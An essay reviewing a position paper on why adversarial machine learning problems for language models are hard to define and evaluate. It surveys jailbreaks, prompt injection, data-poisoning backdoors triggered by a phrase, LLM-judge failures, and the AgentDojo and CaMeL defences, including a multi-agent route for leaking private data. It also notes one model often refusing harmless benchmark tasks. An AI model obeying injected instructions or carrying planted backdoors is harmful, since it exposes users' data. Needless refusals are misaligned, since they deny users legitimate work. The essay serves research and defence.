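# Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr on ill-defined problems in adversarial machine learning

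## The paper and the decade of research behind it

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued that security problems in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the problems researchers had studied earlier in image classifiers, and that progress had been slow even on those simpler problems. They warned that another decade of work might bring no meaningful progress.

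Their field is adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. An early example is a 2004 talk by John Graham-Cumming on beating spam filters. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that a small malicious change to an input could get it past a classifier, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep neural networks that label images. Szegedy's group named such an input an adversarial example, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). The term now covers any input designed to force a wrong output.

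Before anyone can test a defence, its makers have to state what it should withstand. This statement is called a threat model, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They point out that without a threat model, a claim of security is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can paint over the input image or tamper with the network itself. They advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, a principle that cryptographers adopted in the nineteenth century. An attack built with that knowledge against a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

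### A small problem with exact rules

The standard test of the image era uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and lorry. Call an image x, its correct label y and the classifier f. The attacker chooses a change δ, and the classifier sees x + δ. The attack succeeds if

‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The first condition limits the size of the change. Each pixel has a brightness value for red, green and blue, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attacker may change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. They may change every value at once, because only the largest single change counts toward the limit. This limit belongs to a family called ℓp bounds, where p specifies how the size of the change is measured.

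The problem is well-defined because the threat model, the criterion of success and the test leave no room for judgment. Two teams that test the same classifier against the same δs will agree on every image about whether the attack worked. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) recalls that many early papers either never said what they meant by a "close" image or measured closeness in odd ways. The 2017 paper he looks back on, written with David Wagner, helped standardize the distances used in this problem.

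Nobody expected real attackers to respect the limit. Carlini notes that someone who wants to fool a filter can make very large changes or invent a new input from scratch. The limit is there because a change of 8 steps almost never alters what a picture shows, so the right label stays the same and any new answer is an error. The argument for studying such an artificial problem is that a system that fails it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too, although passing it proves much less.

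### What an attack can measure

In an invented case with 100 test images, a classifier labels 90 correctly before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack then finds a permitted δ that changes the label for 40 of those 90, so its success rate is 40 out of 90, or 44%. The classifier still labels the other 50 correctly, so its measured robust accuracy is 50%.

The true robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right both unaltered and under every permitted δ. No attack can try every δ. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 brightness values, and with up to 17 settings for each (8 steps down, 8 up, or no change), the number of permitted images has nearly 3,800 digits. An attack that finds a harmful δ proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. The 50% in the example is therefore an upper bound. A better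 attack might flip 45 images and lower the figure to 45%, but no attack can raise it.

Random testing is even worse. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it does not depend on luck. Researchers therefore care about worst-case robustness, which is how well a system withstands the strongest attack the threat model allows.

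A bound from the other side requires a proof, or certificate, that no permitted δ changes the answer for a given image. Brau and colleagues describe a way to obtain one that takes little computation. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Suppose its builders have constrained it so that changing each brightness value by at most ε changes each score by at most Lε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. At worst, the winning score drops by Lε and the runner-up rises by Lε, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2Lε. If the gap is wider than that, the answer cannot change. With L = 10 and ε = 8/255, the threshold is about 0.63, so an image whose top two scores differ by 0.7 is provably safe. If they differ by 0.5, the calculation doesn't prove safety, though the image may well be safe.

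The share of images that are both correctly labelled and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. If 30 of the 100 images in the example meet both conditions, robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%. A certificate also applies only to the images for which someone has computed it, and it guarantees only that the network's answer is stable, so a confidently wrong answer can be certified too.

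Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both bounds for networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One network, which they trained to make proof easier, kept 36.69% accuracy under attack, and their verification software proved 35.84%, so the bounds are less than a point apart. Another network of the same design, which they trained only to resist attacks, kept 41.99%, but the software could not certify any of the first ten images within its time limit of 1,000 seconds. Its true accuracy under attack could therefore be almost anywhere between 0 and 42%. The tighter bounds came with lower accuracy on unaltered images, 53.69% against 73.55% for the other network.

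### Thirteen defences, tested again

Most published defences came without certificates, so confidence in them depended on how hard their developers had tried to break them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the defences at ICLR 2018, one of the three leading machine learning conferences, and found that the vast majority only made adversarial examples harder for standard attack programs to find. Slightly modified programs still found them, so the networks were no more robust. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues responded to such failures with guidance that included a long checklist of ways a test can mislead.

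Researchers did start testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost none of the new defences were tested this way in 2017, one third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. To find out whether the defences had improved along with the testing, they picked thirteen from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on every one. They circumvented all thirteen using techniques already in the literature. Most of the defences added no robustness over a comparable model without them.

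Some of the drops were extreme. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All replaced part of the network with a function that jumps abruptly, to mislead attacks that follow the network's gradients (the directions in which a small change does the most damage). For a version that also used adversarial training (training the network on attacked images), the original paper claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues measured 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does better, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had made the network less robust. *The Odds are Odd* proposed a second defence, which added random noise to each input and rejected the input if its scores shifted in a suspicious way. The paper reported detecting 71.4% of adversarial examples at the same limit. In the new test the defence detected none, a lower rate than its false alarms on harmless images.

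The group chose the thirteen defences for variety, not at random, so the fact that all thirteen failed does not give a failure rate for the whole literature. The group also allowed that some version of the underlying ideas might help if strong tests backed it up. But expert reviewers had accepted these papers, and when the group wrote to all the defences' authors in advance, all but one set, who never answered, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

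Carlini had expected to find that defences were "undeniably" better. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), he wrote that he was most bothered by how familiar the failures were. Only three of the thirteen papers had skipped a serious adaptive attack. The rest had tried one but made it too weak, often after arguing at length that their defence did more than confuse the attack program, though Carlini thought that was all it did. He blamed the difficulty of such tests and a shortage of reviewers who know how to check them, with each big conference receiving fifty to a hundred defence papers. He also blamed a conflict of interest, since someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

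The same episode can be read more encouragingly, in a way that matters for what Rando and his co-authors later argued. Although the field was bad at producing sound defences, it was quite good at detecting unsound ones. The refutations held up, with little left to dispute, because each defence had come with a numerical result, a stated limit on the attacker and public or shared code, and the second team attacked within that limit.

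### Where the image problem stands

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed its 98 entries for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The most robust, a large network with an add-on called MeanSparse, labels 93.6% of untouched images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The average accuracy under attack across the entries is 53.44%. The best ordinary classifiers, which are not designed for robustness, label 99.5% of untouched images correctly. None of the 98 entries is newer than 2024.

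The 75.28% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as any attack result is, and perhaps a loose one. AutoAttack is the same for every entry, so the leaderboard's maintainers invite adaptive attacks. Amini and colleagues (2024) tested an adaptive attack against their own method, *MeanSparse*, on a much smaller network, and it lowered accuracy more than a standard attack did. The highest proven robust accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, from a specialised network called SortNet.

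The best defenses for tiny pictures in ten classes get about three in four right under attack, and about two in five with a guarantee. Rando and his co-authors call problems of this kind "largely unsolved", which seems fair for a toy problem after a decade. These results are still much better than those of an undefended network, which usually scores near zero on the same test.

### One argument, two titles

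Carlini and Tramèr had produced a good part of this record themselves before they wrote the 2025 paper with Rando and Zhang. The four posted it as a preprint on 4 February 2025, when Rando, Zhang and Tramèr were at ETH Zurich and Carlini was at Google DeepMind. That year they presented a shorter version at an IEEE workshop on deep learning security, with the case studies and the replies to opposing views in appendices. The paper then appeared at ICML 2026 as *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. ("Position" marks a paper that mainly argues for a view rather than reporting new results.) By then Rando and Carlini had moved to Anthropic, whose Claude models are among the systems that researchers in this field attack.

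The text changed less than the cover page between the 2025 and 2026 versions. In the 2025 abstract, the authors warn that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress". In the 2026 abstract, they changed the wording to "may be failing", so the concern is now about the present. They also cut some paragraphs from the case studies, but the argument is otherwise nearly the same.

The 2025 title suits the paper better, though, because the new one makes a stronger claim than anything in the text. In their discussion of other views, Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may in general be harder to attack, and that the field may be getting better at preventing average-case failures. Their complaint is about worst-case security, which they say "we have barely improved", and about tests too weak to show whether anything has changed. Neither slight improvement nor doubt about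 how to measure progress amounts to a finding that there has been none.

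## The authors' case: harder to define, to solve and to evaluate

An image classifier performs one task, and anyone can check its answer against the correct label. A language model, trained on a large part of the internet, writes free text about any subject. Rando and colleagues argue that the move from classifiers to language models removes most of what made the 8/255 problem precise. They list seven difficulties and trace them through six research areas.

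Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. Poisoning means tampering with the training data. Membership inference means trying to find out whether a particular text was in the training data, and unlearning means trying to remove knowledge from a model after training. Some developers also try to build "un-finetunable" models, which keep their safeguards even when an attacker trains them further.

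| Harder to | Difficulty | Areas where the authors find it |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Defining success | All six |
| Define | Bounding attacks | All except membership inference |
| Define | Delimiting data | Poisoning, membership inference, unlearning |
| Solve | Searching for attacks | All except membership inference |
| Solve | Building principled defences | All except membership inference |
| Evaluate | Measuring harm and usefulness | All except membership inference |
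| Evaluate | Reproducing results | Jailbreaks, poisoning, prompt injection, membership inference |

### What counts as an attack

Researchers who study jailbreaks need to know when one has worked, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies checked the output for certain strings of words. Most now use another language model, known as an LLM judge, to classify the output as harmful or not, so the definition is whatever that model applies. Human judgment is imperfect too, because a non-expert can't easily tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work.

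Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, suggest testing only whether a model departs from what its developer intended. This removes some of the moral disagreement from the test. But someone still has to decide whether an answer breaks the developer's rules, and Beyer and colleagues concede that this is probably ill-defined too, because language is ambiguous. Even AdvBench, a widely used set of requests that are all supposed to be plainly harmful, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries.

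The size limit on attacks disappears for a related reason. In the image problem, the limit kept the right answer fixed. Without it, an attacker could swap a picture of a cat for one of a dog and get the answer "dog", which would be correct. But a developer who never wants a model to give out bomb-making instructions means this to hold whatever the user types. The attack has no original input to stay close to, so researchers nearly always allow any input. More careful testing would not bring the limit back, because its absence follows from the developer's goal.

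When attackers can enter any input, it is also unclear which successes should count as real attacks. A user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output but exposes no new weakness. Nobody has a general rule for excluding such cases.

The attacker may also be able to change the model. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the network, and anyone who has them can fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples. Allowing this in the image problem would be pointless, because the attacker could train the classifier to be wrong. For a language model with safeguards, it is a serious threat. It is also much harder to test against than changes to the input, because the space of possible changes to the weights often has a thousand times as many dimensions and the tester has more settings to get wrong.

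"Un-finetunable" is hard to define. Anyone who holds a model's weights can edit them, so a defence can at most prevent those edits from teaching the model anything the attacker wants while leaving it otherwise useful. Testers have no agreed way to measure either what the model has learned or how useful it remains.

With prompt injection, the attacker's goal is often clear. If the attacker wants the model to send an email that the user never requested, a tester can check whether the email went out. Rando and his co-authors still list this area among those where success is hard to define, even though they also say that testers can measure it directly. The difficulty is the range of possible attacks, since almost anything the model reads can carry an instruction, and a model that uses tools may read something new at every step. Researchers often can't see the intermediate steps, so they have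 little to guide them towards stronger attacks.

### Where the training data ends

In CIFAR-10, each photograph is a separate item, and researchers know which ones the classifier trained on. Text from the web comes in copies, near copies, quotations and summaries. A model that can recount much of the plot of *Harry Potter* may have trained on the novels, but it could also have learned the story from Wikipedia, reviews and fan discussions. Whether the novels were in the training set still has a literal answer, but that answer no longer shows where the model's knowledge came from. A plain "no" would be misleading if the training set lacked the novels but included thousands of pages about them.

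Developers also rarely publish their training data, and some add newer material after the official cut-off date, so outside researchers struggle to assemble texts that a model has certainly never seen. Some have used texts published after the cut-off, but these differ from older texts in topic and style, so an attack may succeed by detecting their age. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Debeshee Das, Zhang and Tramèr in which classifiers with no access to the model beat the best reported attacks on several such benchmarks.

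Unlearning began as the precise task of removing one data point's influence, so that nobody could distinguish the resulting model from one that had never trained on it. Computer scientists found exact solutions to that problem. Now developers want to remove whole subjects, such as *Harry Potter* or the knowledge needed for bioweapons, which don't correspond to any list of data points. A developer who removes too much knowledge related to bioweapons will damage what the model knows about ordinary virology. It's also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked, because models can retain knowledge in their weights after they stop producing it, as several studies have found.

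### Weaker searches and weaker guarantees

Programs that attack image models follow the gradient, changing the image slightly at each step. Text can't be changed this gradually, because there is nothing halfway between two words. No one has a formula for harm that a program could maximise either, so programs that attack language models optimise a substitute they can compute. When Rando and his co-authors wrote the paper, human attackers still did better than these programs.

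This also makes defences harder to assess, because a weaker search leaves a larger gap between the measured upper bound on robustness and the true value. A language model that withstands today's attack programs has therefore passed an easier test than an image classifier that withstands AutoAttack.

Certificates are even harder to obtain. The Lipschitz calculation needs a limit on the input change and a gap between class scores, and neither exists for a model that accepts any text and writes free-form answers. Defenders instead train models on known attacks, disturb the models' internal signals during training, add external filters or randomly alter the input. Some of these methods may work well, but nobody can calculate a guarantee for any of them. Rando and colleagues are not surprised that the first tests of several such defences overestimated how well they worked.

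### When the judge is also the filter

When a defence and its evaluation use the same LLM judge, the evaluation can miss the harmful outputs that the defence missed. In a hypothetical example, an attacker makes 100 attempts on a model and every attempt produces a harmful output, but the judge flags only 90 of them. The developer adds a filter that runs this judge on every output and blocks whatever it flags, so 10 harmful outputs get through. The judge passes those 10 again when a researcher uses it to evaluate the defence, so the measured attack success rate is 0% although the true rate is 10%.

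The error can also reverse a comparison between defences. Suppose another developer's filter stops 95 of the 100 outputs, and the judge recognises 4 of the remaining 5 as harmful. The measured attack success rate is then 4%, while the true rate is 5%. The first defence looks better, although it lets through twice as many harmful outputs.

A judge that recognises 90% would be better than many real ones. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked judges against 596 outputs that people had labelled. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, but about one in six of the outputs it flagged was harmless. For three LLM judges that proportion was roughly similar or lower, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful outputs. Gao also tried to fool the LLM judges without altering the harmful text, and changed their verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time.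 *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that many judges performed close to random guessing on outputs from models under attack, and that their performance varied widely depending on which model was attacked.

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.27 million outputs from ten kinds of attack on 25 models. One judge defines a successful jailbreak more strictly and, as expected, reported lower success rates. But the gap between the two judges was uneven. It reached 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, and it varied widely even among four models descended from Mistral 7B. This unevenness matters because a judge that was equally wrong about every model would still rank them correctly.

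In one case, human checking overturned a result. OpenAI researchers had compared the company's o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a published chart that an automated judge had scored o1 as resisting 87.5% of the requests and Claude 78.9%. If the two models were equally robust, a gap that large would appear only about four times in a thousand. Human checkers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The automated judge had scored both models too low, Claude by much more. The OpenAI paper's overall conclusion still holds because it also rested on larger internal tests.

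Errors also arise before any judge is involved. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack program on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, using several set-ups that a competent researcher might choose. Attack success ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the standard instructions that come before a user's message. On an older Llama model, mishandling a single space character cut measured success from 91% to 63%, which would make the model look far more robust than it is. Each test used only 100 requests, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

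A defence also has to leave the model useful. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and it would rank first on a test that measures only harm. Accuracy on unaltered pictures shows whether an image classifier is still useful, but people use language models for too many things for one number to measure their usefulness. According to Beyer and colleagues, many papers on defences report scores on general ability tests but don't check whether the model has started refusing harmless questions, such as how to pop a balloon by stabbing it.

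The last of the seven difficulties is reproducing results. Many influential models run only on their developers' servers, and developers change them without notice, often to block an attack that researchers have just reported. These changes benefit users, but they prevent a second team from repeating the first team's test. If the attack now fails, the second team can't tell whether the developer fixed the weakness, blocked only that attack or changed something unrelated. The researchers who broke thirteen image defences in 2020 didn't have this problem because the defences they tested didn't change.

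### Two claims that later experiments tested

Some of the seven difficulties are matters of principle, but two of the authors' claims are about cost, and other experiments have since tested them. One is that proper poisoning experiments on leading models are infeasible, because a researcher would have to train models from scratch with and without the poisoned data, and a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

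Eight months after the preprint, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reported on 72 models they had trained from scratch. Rando was a lead author and Carlini a senior adviser. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

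The team avoided the problem of defining success by choosing gibberish as the target behaviour, which a program can measure without a judge having to decide what is harmful. The result is therefore narrow. Anthropic called the study "the largest poisoning investigation to date" but limited the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), again including Rando and Carlini, found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a planted behaviour can survive this training in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

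Taken literally, the claim about leading models stands. Even OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, about fifteen times as many as the largest model in the poisoning study. But Rando and colleagues were too pessimistic in also concluding that researchers cannot run thorough comparisons or establish proper baselines. Souly and colleagues did both, with models large enough to reveal a trend. Extending that trend to the leading models is still extrapolation, but it is better informed than was possible before.

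The claim about membership inference has held up less well. Rando and his co-authors argued that nobody can properly evaluate such attacks on generative models, because it would mean retraining the model without the text in question. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this by training more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million web documents. Every document was therefore in the training data of some models but not others, which allowed the comparison the test requires.

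They scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training set. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Against models trained once on a standard amount of data, the attack scored between 0.547 and 0.699. It passed 0.7 only under less typical conditions, such as ten passes through the same data, which gave 0.797. Membership was also a poor guide to what could be extracted from a model. Of the 1,000 documents that the attack flagged most strongly in one model, 713 were in the training data, but the team could not extract any of those with meaningful probability.

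Banaei and colleagues came closer to real practice. They repeated an official 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, adding one document from each of a set of matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. As a reference, they used the developer's own run, which lacked the insertions. Even with this nearly ideal reference, which no real attacker would have, the attack reached an AUC of only 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of documents the model had not trained on, it detected 3.8% of those the model had trained on once. Collections were much easier to detect. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on the set.

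So researchers can evaluate membership inference by retraining, at least on models of up to a billion parameters and with training data they control. The low scores are findings from the kind of test the authors thought impractical. Outsiders still can't run this test on a closed commercial model. Researchers have also used membership inference to check that unlearning has removed a document's influence, but an attack that misses 96% of the documents a model trained on can't confirm that.

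The OLMo experiment supports the authors' *Harry Potter* argument. Training once on a scientific paper raised the model's average log-probability for its tokens by 0.023 more than for those of a matched paper that the team had left out. But the average for the left-out papers also rose, by 0.042, most likely because the model had trained on other scientific papers. Someone who compared the two models on a single paper, with no unseen papers as a baseline, could easily mistake the effect of similar texts for proof that the model had trained on that paper.

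## What researchers should work on: narrow problems or real systems

In *Position*, Rando and his co-authors see at least two good reasons to write a paper on adversarial machine learning: to expose a weakness in a real system, or to improve scientific understanding. They want researchers to state which reason applies and others to judge the paper by it.

Researchers who expose a real weakness may leave "harmful" undefined if the possible harm is clear and immediate. It was worth showing that people can get language models to produce harmful text, even though nobody could measure the harm exactly. Researchers whose goal is understanding should choose a formal problem they can study rigorously, as earlier researchers did with the 8/255 limit on changes to images.

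In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues started from a similar question, why anyone would test a defence at all, and gave three common reasons. One is that a real adversary will attack the system. Another is scientific, because robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. Small changes to the input can make a classifier that outperforms humans do no better than random guessing.

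Rando and his co-authors rest their case for narrow problems on the inference that researchers who can't make progress on carefully scoped problems have "little hope" with the broader ones. This inference is sound when the narrow problem is a special case of the broad one, as with the 8/255 limit. It is weaker when developers can redesign the system around the model, because a system can be secure even if the model inside it is not. Carlini and Tramèr themselves helped design one such defence, CaMeL.

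### Which new attacks deserve a paper

Rando gave more detailed advice in a 2025 post for ICLR Blogposts. He complained that jailbreak research had become a contest like ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark where teams competed for years over small gains in accuracy. He advised researchers to ask, before starting a project, whether they will find a new weakness or only a better way to exploit an old one. The typical paper he had in mind takes models already known to be vulnerable to an attack and reports that a variant succeeds 5% more often.

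He thinks researchers should avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. Good reasons include breaking a defence that its developers claim is robust and testing a new kind of system, such as agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Getting around a patch for one attack is not enough, because researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

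In principle, even a slightly stronger attack has some value because it lowers the upper bound on a model's robustness. Rando replies that, in practice, researchers still test defences with GCG, an early automated attack, and ignore its slightly better successors.

The reported gains may not be real either. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, corrects errors in how earlier programs split text into tokens. These and similar fixes raised the measured success of GCG by up to 28% on some models, even though the models, requests and attack algorithm stayed the same. A reported 5% gain over a rival attack may therefore come from a bug in the researcher's implementation of that rival attack.

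Rando later added colleagues' replies to his post. Some argued that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but thought those people should work on more promising problems where they can. Others pointed out that researchers are bad judges of their own impact and tend to believe their paper is the one worth writing. Rando called this a great point and recommended talking to outside colleagues while a project is still an idea.

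Carlini (2026), in *How to win a best paper award*, supports both sides. He tells researchers to choose problems for their impact, and says the world needs no more attacks on image classifiers, although he is better at them than he was a decade ago. But he calls it "remarkably hard" to assess a paper's impact before it is finished. In a typical year he thinks one or two of his papers could be great, and he writes the rest because good-enough papers help him find better ideas.

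If Carlini finds this hard, a first-year doctoral student is unlikely to do better. That matters because Rando offers his criteria as a standard for accepting papers at the main conferences, as well as a prompt for reflection. Some criteria suit reviewing better than others, since a reviewer can check whether an attack breaks a defence that nobody has broken before but can only guess what a paper will lead to.

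### Problems that a program can score

Later in February 2025, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) published much the same diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They describe the paper by Rando and his co-authors as concurrent and complementary, since it has detailed case studies while they concentrate on what to do next. Stephen Casper, one of Schwinn's co-authors, also commented on drafts of Rando's post.

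Their first proposal is to test one kind of harm at a time. Existing benchmarks mix several, so a poor total score may reflect a developer's policy rather than a weak defence. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, but not every developer trains its models to avoid it. Schwinn and colleagues suggest narrower tests, such as one containing only explicit instructions to use slurs. A program can search the output for slurs, so the test doesn't need an LLM judge, and researchers don't have to read a wide range of disturbing material.

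This works for slurs because the harm is in the words themselves. No list of forbidden words would catch all bomb-making instructions, because the same knowledge can take many forms and can be spread over several answers that each look harmless. Rando and colleagues describe this problem in reply to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on images. According to that view, a language model should simply never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for some pictures and not for others.

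The second proposal would restore a check that researchers lost when they moved from images to text. An attacker who may replace the whole picture can always change a classifier's answer, so an attack program that fails with no limit on its changes must be faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no such limit, and testers can't tell whether the model is robust or the program is weak. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. The testers can recognise the key, and they know that some input obtains it because they chose the trigger, so an attack program that doesn't obtain it must be faulty.

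The trigger would need careful design. No program would find a long random string, and testing with one would reveal little about how these programs perform against ordinary models, whose weaknesses nobody planted. But the proposal does separate how well a program searches from whether what it finds is harmful, which most jailbreak tests mix up.

Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to concentrate on open models, since nobody has yet made even a fairly small 7-billion-parameter model robust. They ask companies to keep fixed versions of commercial models available to researchers for guaranteed periods, and reviewers to prefer well-documented attacks to the newest ones. They promised to reassess their arguments after a year or more and invited critics to take part.

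*AdversariaLLM* puts some of this into practice, and cites both position papers as calls for the consistency it is meant to provide. It brings together 12 attack algorithms, tests for harmful answers and needless refusals, and 13 judges from earlier work. It also records the queries, time and computation each attack uses, and measures the effort of finding an input separately from that of sampling the model's answers. This partly makes up for the missing limit on what an attacker can write, because researchers can compare attacks that use the same resources.

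The toolbox works mainly with open models and doesn't yet support defences added around a model, such as filters. It also can't make a bad judge accurate. If every team uses the same judge, their results become comparable, but any errors in its judgements will affect all of them.

### AgentDojo: checking what the agent did

Prompt injection suits this approach well, since its success is often easy to check. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang, Tramèr and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated workplaces with such things as email, calendars and bank accounts. It combines 97 user tasks with a smaller set of attacker goals to make 629 test cases. In one task, the user asks how many appointments they have on a certain day. An attacker might try to get a security code sent to an outside address.

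Each task and each goal comes with a short piece of code that inspects the simulated workplace before and after the agent works in it. The team rejected LLM judges because an instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

They report three numbers:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effects
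- targeted attack success rate, the share in which the attacker's goal is met

An agent that stopped working whenever it read anything suspicious would do well on the third measure and badly on the second.

AgentDojo defines success exactly but still sets no limit on the attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is "extremely easy" to build a defence that stops any one attack, and asked other researchers to keep adding new attacks.

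In 2024 the best models completed fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks even without an attack. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, report 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They also adapted the benchmark for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without an added defence. They caution against reading this as immunity, because adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model in larger tests. A zero success rate on AgentDojo may mean only that its attacks have become too weak. Another model, Claude Fable 5, often refused the harmless tasks, and the team suspects that it associated the setting with attacks. If so, the benchmark itself partly caused those refusals.

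### CaMeL: a guarantee and its price

CaMeL's design avoids the search problem. Edoardo Debenedetti, Carlini, Tramèr and others introduced the system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models. The first receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The second processes emails, web pages and other untrusted material when the program calls for it, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against security policies before any tool acts on it.

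Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, illustrate the idea with a user who wants to send today's schedule to their boss. The program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. An attacker who controls a calendar entry can change the text of the email but can't add a step or redirect the email, because the program was complete before any model read the entry.

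This property is called control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't create new ones. The guarantee holds for any text the attacker might write, including text that completely takes over the second model. CaMeL achieves this by restricting the agent, whereas researchers working on the image problem obtained exact rules by restricting the attacker.

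The guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and the software that runs the program works correctly. It therefore doesn't protect someone who pastes an attacker's text into their request. Control-flow integrity also doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting the data that passes through a permitted step. The security policies are meant to handle such cases, for instance by blocking an email that would send private data to someone with no right to see it, but they only work if somebody writes them well.

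Some manipulation remains possible whatever the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues had already noted in the AgentDojo paper that if a user asks for a hotel recommendation, a hidden instruction in one hotel's listing may get that hotel recommended. The agent takes no forbidden action, and because hotels are allowed to praise themselves, it is again hard to define what counts as an attack.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger gap. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The coordinator included a summary of the database's contents in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Text planted in the database could therefore make the messaging agent send private data to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own program. The team then proved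 that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source of data has some user request for which the guarantee fails.

They repaired the fault by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repaired version. The proof shows that the 0.2% reflects a hole an attacker could look for deliberately, though it might have seemed negligible from the benchmark results alone. This is good evidence that formal problems let researchers build on one another's work. Because the original guarantee was stated precisely, a second team could show exactly where it stopped holding and extend it.

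On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The repaired version lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest. An LLM judge that was given the expected answers scored these tasks. Much of the difficulty is that the first model has to plan everything before it sees any data, so the developers must also describe in advance what each tool returns. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences based on prompts or filters.

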